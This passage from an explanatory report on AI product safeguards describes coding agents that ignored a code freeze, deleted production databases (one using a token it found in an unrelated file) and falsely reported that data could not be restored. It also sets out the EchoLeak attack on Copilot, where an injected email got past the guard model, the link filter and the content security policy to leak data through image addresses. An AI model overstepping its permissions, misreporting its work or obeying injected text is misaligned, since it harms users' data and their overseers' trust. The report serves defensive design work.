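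A recent experiment with generative AI found a gentler decline. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five.

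These bids fell by only $0.06, less than the tool's apparent value did. Someone who expected it to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would value the chance at $0.45 after one failure in ten and at $0.25 after five, a fall of $0.20. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may have kept all the bids low.

Anthis and colleagues expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, but the bids did not differ significantly, at $0.23 and $0.25. A bot's mistake on a simple question may therefore put users off no more than a mistake on a hard one. However, every participant saw at least one failure, so the experiment can't show the effect of a tool's first error. The tool also didn't send anyone a false statement about their own account.

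### Slow to win, quick to lose?

According to a common saying, trust is slow to win and quick to lose. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, measured both directions with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw an AI's answer about some moving dots together with how confident the AI was, then guessed whether the answer was right and found out immediately. Li and Steyvers describe the change in a participant's baseline trust with a simple rule:

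new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − expectation)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and the expectation is the probability the participant had assigned to the AI being right. A higher learning rate means that trust changes more for the same difference between outcome and expectation. If people always lost trust faster than they gained it, the learning rate would always be higher after errors than after correct answers.

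It was higher after errors when the AI was overconfident, at 0.46 compared with 0.29 after correct answers. When the AI was underconfident, the pattern reversed, with 0.51 after correct answers and 0.14 after errors. People seem to have learned most from outcomes that contradicted the AI's stated confidence. They also trusted the AI somewhat from the start, believing that it would be right about 65% of the time when it reported 50% confidence.

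For one group, Li and Steyvers also reversed the confidence signal, so the AI was more often wrong when it was more confident. In that group, 44% of participants never properly learned to read the signal, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Customers may find it just as hard to adjust to a support bot that sounds most certain when it is inventing something, and Sam sounded entirely certain about the policy it invented.

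None of these participants could leave, however. They saw 50 answers in about nine minutes, with feedback after each. A customer who cancels after one bad answer never sees the good ones that follow, so their trust can stay low even if continued use would have restored it. The saying may describe customers who leave better than it describes those who stay. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were in a similar position to customers who leave, since a single choice settled which predictions would determine their bonus.

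### What brings trust back

Anysphere responded to the outcry with an apology and an explanation. Experiments suggest that both help a little. In *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, Konopka and Wiesche (2025) had a conversational agent misunderstand people, or fail to understand them, and then try one of four repairs. People trusted the agent more when it apologized, gave an explanation or offered alternatives than when it attempted no repair. Asking users questions did not increase trust, perhaps because it left them part of the work.

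Most other research on trust repair concerns robots, and its results may not carry over to support emails. The University of Michigan School of Information describes an analysis that pooled 22 such studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but attempts to repair trust had only a small effect overall. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews the literature and ranks an apology combined with an explanation among the most effective repairs, with specific explanations working better than generic ones.

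The content of the explanation also matters. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a human or robotic partner let people down, then explained either that it had made an error or that it had deliberately taken a route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error restored every aspect of trust that the researchers measured, while explaining it as a deliberate choice restored only belief in the partner's ability, not in its good intentions or integrity.

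This may help to explain why the Cursor affair grew so quickly. A bug caused the logouts, but Sam's email made them seem deliberate, and apparently meant that people with two computers would have to pay twice. Truell explained that the logouts were an error, which people forgive more easily. But the company had chosen to sign a bot's emails with a human name, and explaining the bug could not excuse that.

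The evidence conflicts on whether blaming someone else would have helped. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews robot experiments in which apologies that accepted the blame did well, while *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes one in which blaming outside factors worked best. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a vendor's summary of a study on AI apologies, also favours blaming outside factors. Anysphere could hardly have done so honestly, since both the bot and the bug were its own.

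Apologies may also suit invented facts less well than familiar mistakes. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) asked 162 people to compare routine, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Participants generally preferred explanatory apologies, but after hallucinations, where a model states something false as fact, they did not agree on a preferred type. Every option included an apology, so the study can't show whether some people would have preferred a plain correction.

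*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate, and that a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler repair would have. A company that apologizes therefore still has to prevent the next error, and it should be careful about promising that there won't be one. Good performance later can restore some trust, but only among customers who haven't already left. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites research by Han and Ko, who found that corrections in later conversations partly repaired a sharp loss of trust.

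### Refusals also lose users

A support bot that refused every question about policy would never invent a policy, but it would be useless to most customers. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how people judge refusals. They gave 480 people in the US eight questions each to ask a chatbot and collected 3,840 ratings. The questions, such as how vaccines work, looked harmless. The researchers told participants to imagine a harmless motive for half of the questions, such as homework, and a harmful one for the other half, such as writing a speech full of false claims.

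The chatbot either answered in full or refused in one of four ways. In a direct refusal it gave no reason, in an explained refusal it gave one, and in a redirection it offered related information instead. In partial compliance it gave only a general answer, without saying that it was holding anything back. The table shows average ratings on seven-point scales, calculated from the study's regression results.

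| Response | Would use again | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.28 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Explained refusal | 3.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 3.24 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.51 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

A direct refusal cut people's willingness to use the chatbot again by almost three points, about half the distance between the lowest and highest ratings. Giving a reason raised it by about 0.8 of a point compared with a direct refusal. The motive people imagined having made little difference overall, so they disliked a refusal even when pretending to want something harmful.

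Partial compliance, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, is a poor model for customer support. People rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, although it is designed to hide that it is a refusal. Some of its advantage probably comes from users not noticing what they have missed. A vague reply about jokes or vaccines may do no harm, but one about refund deadlines could lead a customer to act on a wrong assumption, as Moffatt did after a clear but false reply. It is safer for a support bot to explain its refusal and offer help from a person.

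The study measured what people said they would do. Participants played a role, saw one prepared reply at a time and had no real need for the answer. A customer locked out of an account might be far more annoyed by a refusal than the participants were, or might tolerate it because switching products is a nuisance.

Still, the numbers are some guide to wording the reply customers see when a safeguard blocks an answer. Suppose a support bot answers 1,000 policy questions a week and gets 10 wrong. A check on quoted sentences might block 8 of those, along with 50 correct replies in which the model had changed a word or two of the quotation. Those 50 are false blocks, and every further filter would add more. If customers read only "I can't answer that", the check may do more damage than the errors it catches. The bot could instead say that it found no published rule on their question and that an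 employee will reply the same day. Most of them would then still get an answer, only later.

### Protections that users notice and protections they never see

Nobody outside Anysphere can say how many customers the false policy drove away. Fortune mentions reports of cancellations but gives no count, and eWeek mentions only threats to cancel. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists cancellations as a consequence, based on such reports. People who announce on Reddit that they are leaving may stay, and others leave without announcing it. The company could compare cancellations in the week after the post with those in the weeks before, then check how many of the customers who cancelled after the post returned.

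Dietvorst and colleagues measured bets, Anthis and colleagues measured bids of a few cents, and Zheng and colleagues measured stated intentions. Their experiments all suggest that errors or refusals make people less willing to use a system. But a company can't use them to predict how many subscriptions it will lose, so any precise figure for lost trust that a team uses to justify a safeguard is a guess.

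It is clearer which safeguards affect users' trust every day. Users notice labels, refusals, confirmation requests and hand-overs, so a badly tuned one annoys honest people each time it appears. They never see object-level access checks, narrow database permissions or logs, which rarely interfere with legitimate requests when developers set them up properly. Developers therefore don't need to postpone these to avoid trying users' patience.

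But customers can't ask for a protection they don't know is missing. Applicants complained on Reddit about the nonsensical answers of McHire's chatbot, but they couldn't see the missing check that exposed their records. A team that sets its priorities by complaints will fix the chatbot's answers first and may not discover the exposed records until an intruder has found them.

Of the protections that users notice, a label and a way to reach a person can be ready at launch, because they take little work and block nothing. A guard model needs more preparation. The team can first run it on real messages without blocking any, record what it would have blocked, and start blocking only once staff have read those records and found few legitimate requests among them. If the bot only answers questions, that delay is usually acceptable. If it can also issue refunds, the team should withhold that tool,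 or have staff approve each refund, until the trial is over.

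## Replit's coding agent and the deleted database

An agent with tools can turn a mistake into an action, whereas a support bot that invents a policy produces only text. In July 2025, with no attacker involved, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's database even though he had told it to change nothing, then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored.

### What happened to Jason Lemkin's app

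Replit runs a platform where people describe the app they want, and an agent writes the code and sets up the database. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, had spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an app this way. On 18 July, he wrote on X that the agent had kept ignoring his code freezes and then deleted the production database, which holds an app's live data.

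LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts and quotes the agent's replies. The agent reported that it had run "npm run db:push" without asking, despite the directive "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Commands of this kind change a database to match the structure described in the code. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, explains that they delete any data that no longer fits, which is acceptable during development because the data is disposable. According to SaaStr, the agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. The agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is only generated text, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

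When Lemkin then asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible", and that the agent had lacked access to the right internal documentation. Like Cursor's support bot, the agent had given a confident, false answer about its maker's product. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have lost the data for good.

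### What each control would have prevented

Replit used a single database for the live app and for the version that Lemkin and the agent were still changing. SaaStr admits it never imagined that the two versions shared a database. With separate databases, the agent's command would have deleted only the test records in the development database. Separation doesn't remove the danger completely, because changes made in development eventually go live. If an agent deletes a column in development, publishing the app can delete the same column and its data in production.

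The next control is a credential without delete rights. If a program tries to delete anything through a read-only database account, the database returns an error, whatever prompted the attempt. Such an account would have stopped the command even with one database, but it would also have stopped Lemkin's agent from building the app, which required changing tables. With two databases, an agent can have full rights over the development data and read-only access to the live data, which is usually enough to find a bug.

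An approval step would have paused the command until Lemkin agreed to it. He might still have approved a request to run "npm run db:push", which looks like routine work, especially to someone who isn't a developer. A warning that the command would delete 1,206 executive records would have been hard to miss, but code would have had to work out the command's effect before it ran.

Backups can reverse a deletion, as Replit's rollback did for Lemkin, but they can't prevent one. A backup is untested until someone has restored data from it in a trial run. If Lemkin had done that in the first week, he would have known that the agent's answer was wrong. Replit's rollback also discarded every change made after the chosen checkpoint, which could include genuine orders in an app with paying customers.

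### Why the instruction did not protect the data

Lemkin's freeze existed only as text in the model's input. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, but none of them changed what the agent's credential allowed, so the database accepted the command. An instruction can make a model less likely to request a deletion, but it can't create a second database, remove a permission or restore deleted rows. It isn't an approval step either, because it relies on the same model that may make the mistake to stop and ask.

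Other text in the model's input can instead encourage dangerous commands. Madden, who writes for the database toolmaker Prisma, notes that when a tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes a way to bypass the block, such as adding "--force" or "--accept-data-loss". An agent trying to complete a task may follow that suggestion. Older versions of Prisma's software suggested a full reset of the database when they reached a state they could not handle.

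SaaStr could not enforce a code freeze on Replit and still considered the problem unsolved after Replit's fixes. A freeze would hold only if the platform itself rejected every change until the user lifted the freeze.

One failure doesn't show how often agents obey such instructions, and they may obey them most of the time. So the instructions are worth writing, but a team shouldn't rely on them where a single lapse can delete a company's records.

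### What Replit added, and in what order

Masad's reply also listed Replit's fixes. The first was the separation of development and production databases, which he said Replit had started rolling out over the weekend. He then mentioned the existing one-click restore, a change to make the agent search Replit's documentation, and a mode for planning without changing the app.

The releases followed in much the same order. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on 24 July that separate databases were available in beta. On 1 August, Replit gave the agent access to the company's documentation and added a screen that made it easier to tell the two databases apart, according to Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025). A week later, it added suggestions about when to roll back, described in Replit's *August 8, 2025* (2025). On 5 September, Replit (2025)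 released the planning mode.

Under public pressure, Replit began with an ordinary deterministic control that would have prevented the loss. Masad's list contained no guard model to judge the agent's commands. The order is imperfect evidence of Replit's priorities, because a company may release first whatever is nearly finished. Replit had a beta within a week of the deletion, which suggests that it had already done some of the work. Two months before the incident, Replit (2025) had released security scans, previews of earlier versions and a "time travel" feature, all visible to customers, while live and development data still shared a database.

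Replit quickly started separating development and production databases but took much longer to finish. It made its new database the default for all new apps in December 2025. Under the old system, a copied app kept using the original app's database. Replit shut down those shared databases on 8 June 2026, according to its *Development and production databases*, almost eleven months after Lemkin lost his data. Like narrow database permissions, separate databases are easier to set up in a new app than in one that people already use.

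Replit added daily scheduled backups of production databases even later (Replit, *September 4, 2026*, 2026), and they stay off until the customer chooses how long to keep them. Replit may have felt less urgency about backups because its rollback had worked.

The agent can now read live data only through a read-only copy. When a user publishes an app, Replit flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of the production database and waits for approval. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that Replit chose a deterministic tool to carry structural changes from one database to the other. The user can still lose data by mistake at this point, because the data in a renamed column is deleted unless the user confirms that it is the same column.

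### Similar deletions in 2026

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a credential didn't match. It looked for another, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, a storage volume at the hosting company Railway.

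PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete production data. The company's backups were on the same volume, so the deletion erased them too, and the newest copy it could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

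Crane wrote his post before Railway recovered the data. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, reports that PocketOS got everything back and that Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters. He disputes Crane's claim that customers could not limit what a token can do, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. He also confirms that Railway's programming interface deleted volumes immediately, while customers who deleted a volume on its website had 48 hours to undo it.

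Three months later, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied the live database of a developer's personal website. The AI Incident Database dates the case to 28 July. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) traces the loss to one wrong address. The agent ran a Prisma command that compares versions of a database's structure. The command uses a scratch database, which it wipes first, but the agent gave it the live database's address. This reset all 22 tables, including users and reviews. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources, but had to rebuild parts of the site.

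The command was called "prisma migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, so a person asked to approve it might well have agreed. A credential without delete rights, however, would have made the wipe fail.

| Control | Replit, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 | Personal website, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate environments | Missing | Present, but the token worked in both | Missing |
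| Credentials without delete rights | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Approval enforced by code | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Backups that survived | Yes | Only the host's own copies | In part |

Backups were also lost in an earlier case. According to the AI Incident Database, an agent deleted the database of DataTalks.Club, an online course platform, on 26 February 2026, along with its automated snapshots and 2.5 years of data. Amazon's cloud service later restored a snapshot. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small mistake in setting up a new laptop, because of which the automation could not distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. The platform's founder, Alexey Grigorev, argues in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

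Such accidents still happened with newer models a year after Lemkin's loss. The cases can't show how likely they are, because nobody knows how many agents worked on live systems in those months without deleting anything. Reports continued in the autumn. In October, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to the production server.

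### Approvals, undo and sandboxes

Tight permissions limit what an agent can do unsupervised, which is why people use agents in the first place. An agent that can't change a live system can't repair it overnight. Asking a person to approve each action restores some of that ability but takes time. If an agent runs 200 commands a day and each approval takes 15 seconds, the approvals take 50 minutes a day. If one command in 5,000 is destructive, the person sees one about every 25 days, after thousands of harmless requests.

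Few people would still be reading carefully by then. Developers saw a warning in Prisma's older prompts that a reset would lose all their data, but they were still, as Madden puts it, one "y" away from disaster. An agent may even be able to answer such a prompt itself. Crane therefore wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a message to the owner's phone.

Making actions reversible reduces the number of approvals an agent needs. With a soft delete, the system hides the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. An agent can then delete an old volume without asking, and a person can restore it if that was a mistake. Railway has extended its 48-hour waiting period to deletions made through its API, and Replit keeps a removed production database for seven days.

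The waiting period has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. PocketOS noticed its loss immediately, but a less obvious deletion on a Friday afternoon could go unnoticed until Monday, after a 48-hour waiting period has ended. Soft deletes of whole volumes or databases also don't help when an agent deletes rows inside a database, so the team needs backups to recover those rows.

In a sandbox, an agent can work freely on a copy, and a person approves the result once, when it goes live. If a day's 200 commands lead to four releases, approvals take one minute instead of 50, or perhaps 20 minutes if the person spends five minutes checking each release. The agent remains nearly as useful for building and testing. Replit offered more independence after it had introduced separate databases. On 19 September 2025, two months after the deletion, it added a choice of autonomy levels, up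 to fully autonomous planning (Replit, 2025).

A sandbox protects the live system only if the agent can't reach that system from inside it. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but the token in the unrelated file gave it access to production. Teams need to keep live credentials out of every file the agent can read. Copying real customer data into the sandbox also creates another place it can leak from.

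Neither method helps with an email to a customer or a payment to a stranger's account, because nobody can reliably reverse either one. Approvals are most useful for such actions, which is one reason OpenAI's guide to building agents rates tools by risk. If an agent asks only a few times a day and each request shows the recipient and the amount, a person has a reasonable chance of noticing a bad one.

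## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot: protections that must be designed in early

An assistant that reads confidential files needs safeguards that work before data leaves, because stolen data can't be taken back. In January 2025, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, had several such safeguards, including some made specifically for language models, but security researchers got past all of them with a single email.

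### How the data got out

Aim Labs, the research team of the startup Aim Security, found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. The public register of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains that Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adding the best matches to the model's prompt. Outsiders can't use Copilot, but an email they send to an employee can be one of those matches.

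The researchers' email contained an indirect prompt injection. When an employee later asked Copilot about a topic the email covered, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's own documents. The injected instructions made the model put the most sensitive information from its prompt into the address of an image. When the browser requested the image to display the reply, it sent that information to an outside server. The employee didn't have to click anything, so researchers call EchoLeak a zero-click attack.

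Four safeguards should have prevented this or exposed it:

- A guard model screened incoming text for injections. It missed the email because the instructions seemed to address the employee and never mentioned an AI.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them.
- A content security policy, which lists the websites from which a page may load images, blocked unknown servers. But the list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address on request, so the data left through Microsoft's own server.
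- Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have alerted the employee. The email contained an instruction not to mention it, and the model left it out.

These layers slowed the researchers down. After bypassing the link filter, they still needed an employee to click. Images removed the need for a click, but the content security policy blocked them, and the first way around it required the employee to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. But that effort is a weak deterrent, because an attacker has to do the work only once and can then use the same email against many companies.

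The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic controls, but each enforced a narrower rule than Microsoft intended, much as Lilli's parameterised queries left the field names unprotected. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) distinguishes how precisely a developer can state a policy from how firmly the mechanism enforces it. Microsoft chose a suitable kind of mechanism for each policy, using code to block outgoing data and a model to spot manipulation, but the code did not cover every route by which data could leave.

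### The fix, and whether anyone lost data

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. It attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May, and finished before Aim made the flaw public on 11 June 2025. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a fix. Part of the delay came from finding the right teams at Microsoft and explaining a new kind of flaw to them.

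Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips embedded images and the less common link format from incoming external messages, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some situations. These changes close attack routes and restrict inputs, but they don't make the model better at telling instructions from data.

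Microsoft says its general approach is to assume that some injections will succeed and to try to prevent them from doing harm. For example, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way to steal data through images, the company blocked that method, then looked for variants, such as certain untrusted links. EchoLeak's unusual link format shows how easy it is to miss a variant.

No customer is known to have lost data. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and Ravia writes that Aim knew of no victims. An affected employee would have noticed a broken image at most, so the lack of customer reports is weak evidence that no data was stolen. But any stolen data would have had to pass through a Microsoft server, so the company was probably well placed to look for traces.

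Customers could have done little to protect themselves. Ravia believes that no administrator setting would have prevented the attack, although Microsoft does let organisations label sensitive files and stop Copilot from summarising them, which would have left less to steal.

Reddy and Gujral tabulate which safeguards would have stopped the attack, based on public information and their own reasoning, not experiments. They suggest that a strict list of image sources, a list of permitted addresses or human approval of outside content would have kept the data from leaving, but that marking outside text in the prompt would not. They also rate a preference for internal sources as insufficient, although they write elsewhere in the paper that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The difference may be that employees could still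 ask Copilot to include outside mail.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Simon Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", recognised this combination in EchoLeak on the day Aim published it, and set out the risk five days later in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He lists 17 cases since April 2023 in which researchers found such an attack, in products including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out.

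Data could leave Copilot through the browser, which automatically fetched images, even though Copilot could not send emails on its own. A developer who checks only an agent's list of tools would miss this channel, so the check also has to cover whatever displays the reply.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the condition into a design rule. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

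- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not work unsupervised. Someone has to approve its actions, or the developers need another reliable way to check them. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers data theft and also changes such as a payment or a deletion, which can do harm even if no data leaves.

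Meta's example is an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email contains instructions to collect private messages and forward them to the attacker. Removing any one property from the assistant stops the attack.

| What the developer removes | How the assistant changes | Why the theft fails |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
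| Private data | It runs in a test environment without real mail | The model has nothing worth stealing |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft | The stolen text can't reach the attacker |

Each of these protections has drawbacks. An assistant that ignores email from strangers can't handle a new customer's enquiry, and it may still read a stranger's text if a trusted friend forwards it. An assistant without real mail is useful only for development and training. Restricting who the assistant can write to is usually the least disruptive, since a user who wants an inbox summary doesn't need it to write to anyone.

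An agent may also change its combination partway through a session. Meta describes one that first searches the web without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Communication has to be cut off before then because text from the web is still in the prompt when the agent reads the private data.

Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes. Replit's agent, for example, had access to a live database and could change it, but no attacker's text was involved, so a developer could have satisfied the Rule of Two and still lost the data. Meta therefore treats the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes with nobody there to approve their actions.

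### CaMeL on a small email task

Some products need all three properties. For these, researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL (2025), which lets an agent keep its tools but controls which data can reach them. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains it with roughly this task: the user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

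**The plan.** A planning model receives the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the programming language Python, roughly like this:

```
message = latest_email()
address = reader("Find Bob's address", message)
send_email(to=address, text="Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

The planning model has not read the email, so nothing in the email can add a step to the program.

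A special interpreter runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes it to a second model, the reader, which has no tools and must return an email address. If the email contains an instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger, the reader may well try to follow it, but it cannot send anything, so the most it can do is return the wrong address.

The interpreter labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The email came from outside, so its label marks it as untrusted. The address came from the email and inherits that label. The text of the reminder came from the user's request and remains trusted.

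Before each tool runs, the interpreter applies a policy written in ordinary code. The policy always allows reading the latest email, but it allows sending only if the recipient is trusted, for instance because the address is in the user's contacts. If the reader has returned a stranger's address, the interpreter stops and prompts the user.

The labels are CaMeL's main addition to Willison's 2023 design, which already had a planning model and a reader without tools. In that design, the planning model would have sent the message to whatever address the reader returned. A misdirected reminder is harmless, but the same trick works when the user asks the assistant to send Bob a confidential document.

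Willison prefers such a design to a better guard model because an attacker can keep trying. If a guard model misses 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Repeated attempts do not change the result of CaMeL's check.

CaMeL still has gaps. Someone has to write and update the policies, and users who are asked too many questions may approve everything. A malicious email can also change a message's contents without changing its recipient. The protection also depends on what the policies count as sending data. If an employee asks for a summary and the reader model puts private data into the address of an image, CaMeL stops the leak only if a policy or the display code blocks outside images. EchoLeak used this route, so a team that adopted CaMeL would still have to close it.

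### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

According to the paper that introduced it, CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while some of the text they read contains attacks. Results in *ATrust* (2026) support this for security but also show a serious drawback. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older and fairly small model, with and without CaMeL. The table gives the share of tasks the agent completed despite an attack, and the attack success rate. The last figure in the bottom row is the average of the four above it.

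| Type of task | Completed, no defence | Completed, CaMeL | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 64.6% | 55.6% | 18.8% | 0% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 62.9% | 42.9% | 22.9% | 0% |
| Travel | 50.7% | 5.0% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 67.7% | 44.5% | 0.9% | 0% |
| Average | 61.5% | 37.0% | 10.8% | 0.2% |

CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness much more in some types of task than in others. In banking, it stopped every attack and lowered usefulness by 9 percentage points. In travel, it made the agent nearly useless and stopped no more attacks than the model did by itself. One likely reason is that an agent handling travel tasks has to read descriptions and reviews before it can decide what to do next, while CaMeL's planning model has to write the program without seeing them. In banking, by contrast, paying a bill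 usually takes the same steps whatever the bill contains.

*ATrust* proposes a rival defence, so its researchers had no reason to tune CaMeL for its best result. A stronger model would probably also write better programs. In the paper's tests without a defence, the newer Kimi-K2.5 completed 82.4% of tasks under attack. But 19% of the attacks in the Slack tasks still succeeded, so a more capable model still needs a defence.

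Other researchers extended CaMeL in 2026. CaMeL's policies run only when the program is about to use a tool, so a plan can fail halfway through, perhaps after the agent has cancelled one meeting but before it has booked another. *CaMeLoT* adds static verification, which checks a program before it runs, and temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* adapts the design to systems in which several agents work together, tests it with five models, and releases a version of AgentDojo for such systems.

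### Simpler patterns for narrower tasks

CaMeL is the most elaborate design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend. Much simpler ones are enough if the developer is willing to give up a general-purpose agent.

The simplest design lets the model choose from a fixed list of actions and never shows it the results of those actions. For example, a shop's chatbot could recognise that a customer wants to see their last order, and ordinary code would then display a link to it. Text in the order can't influence the model, because the model never reads it. At worst, a malicious customer can get the model to choose a different action from the list. But the chatbot can't help with requests its developers didn't anticipate.

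Another pattern reads each file in a separate model call. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to the accounts department. Each call can answer only yes or no to whether its file is an invoice, and ordinary code collects the files marked yes. Instructions hidden in a malicious file can cause that file to be marked yes, but they can't make the agent open or send any other file.

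Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a harder case, an email assistant that answers a message by looking up the requested information in the user's other emails. If the model fixes its plan before reading anything, a malicious message can't add a new action. But it can still influence what the assistant searches for and writes, and the reply goes to the attacker anyway. The user can check each draft, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that even a careful reader could miss stolen data hidden in invisible characters. Checking is also much harder if the assistant reads drafts aloud through a phone or smartwatch. Developers can remove invisible characters with ordinary code and limit which emails the assistant may search, but some risk remains as long as it uses private data to answer strangers.

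The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar position in December 2025. Writing for the agency, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In ordinary software, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can fix that kind of flaw, but David C thinks they may never fully fix prompt injection. He advises them to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use, and to put most of their effort into deterministic limits on those tools. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong choice. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, since attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack.

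### Why a team might have to decide before launch

Gruss traces EchoLeak to agents that handle trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". He sees either individual controls for each weakness or a new design that separates the two kinds of data more clearly as the remedy. Microsoft could apply individual controls to a product that companies already used. Moving a finished product to a design such as CaMeL is much more work, because the developers have to split one model's work between two, label every source of data and write a policy for every tool.

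Customers also get used to what a product can do. If a travel assistant completes half its tasks at launch and a later security update reduces that to a twentieth, users will feel that the update broke the product. A team that starts with the safer design can choose features that work within it, so it doesn't have to remove features later.

Microsoft has since made some of the work easier with FIDES, an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents, introduced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and checks the labels before a tool runs. Unlike CaMeL, it doesn't require a complete plan in advance, so the model can read data before deciding on its next step.

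In Microsoft's example, an agent reads bug reports from strangers and can post public comments. A malicious report causes it to open a file of passwords. The FIDES framework allows this but labels the contents private. When the agent tries to post a comment, FIDES blocks it or asks a person for approval. By default, FIDES also keeps untrusted text away from the main model by sending it to a second model without tools. This requires an extra model call, and the main model has to work from summaries.

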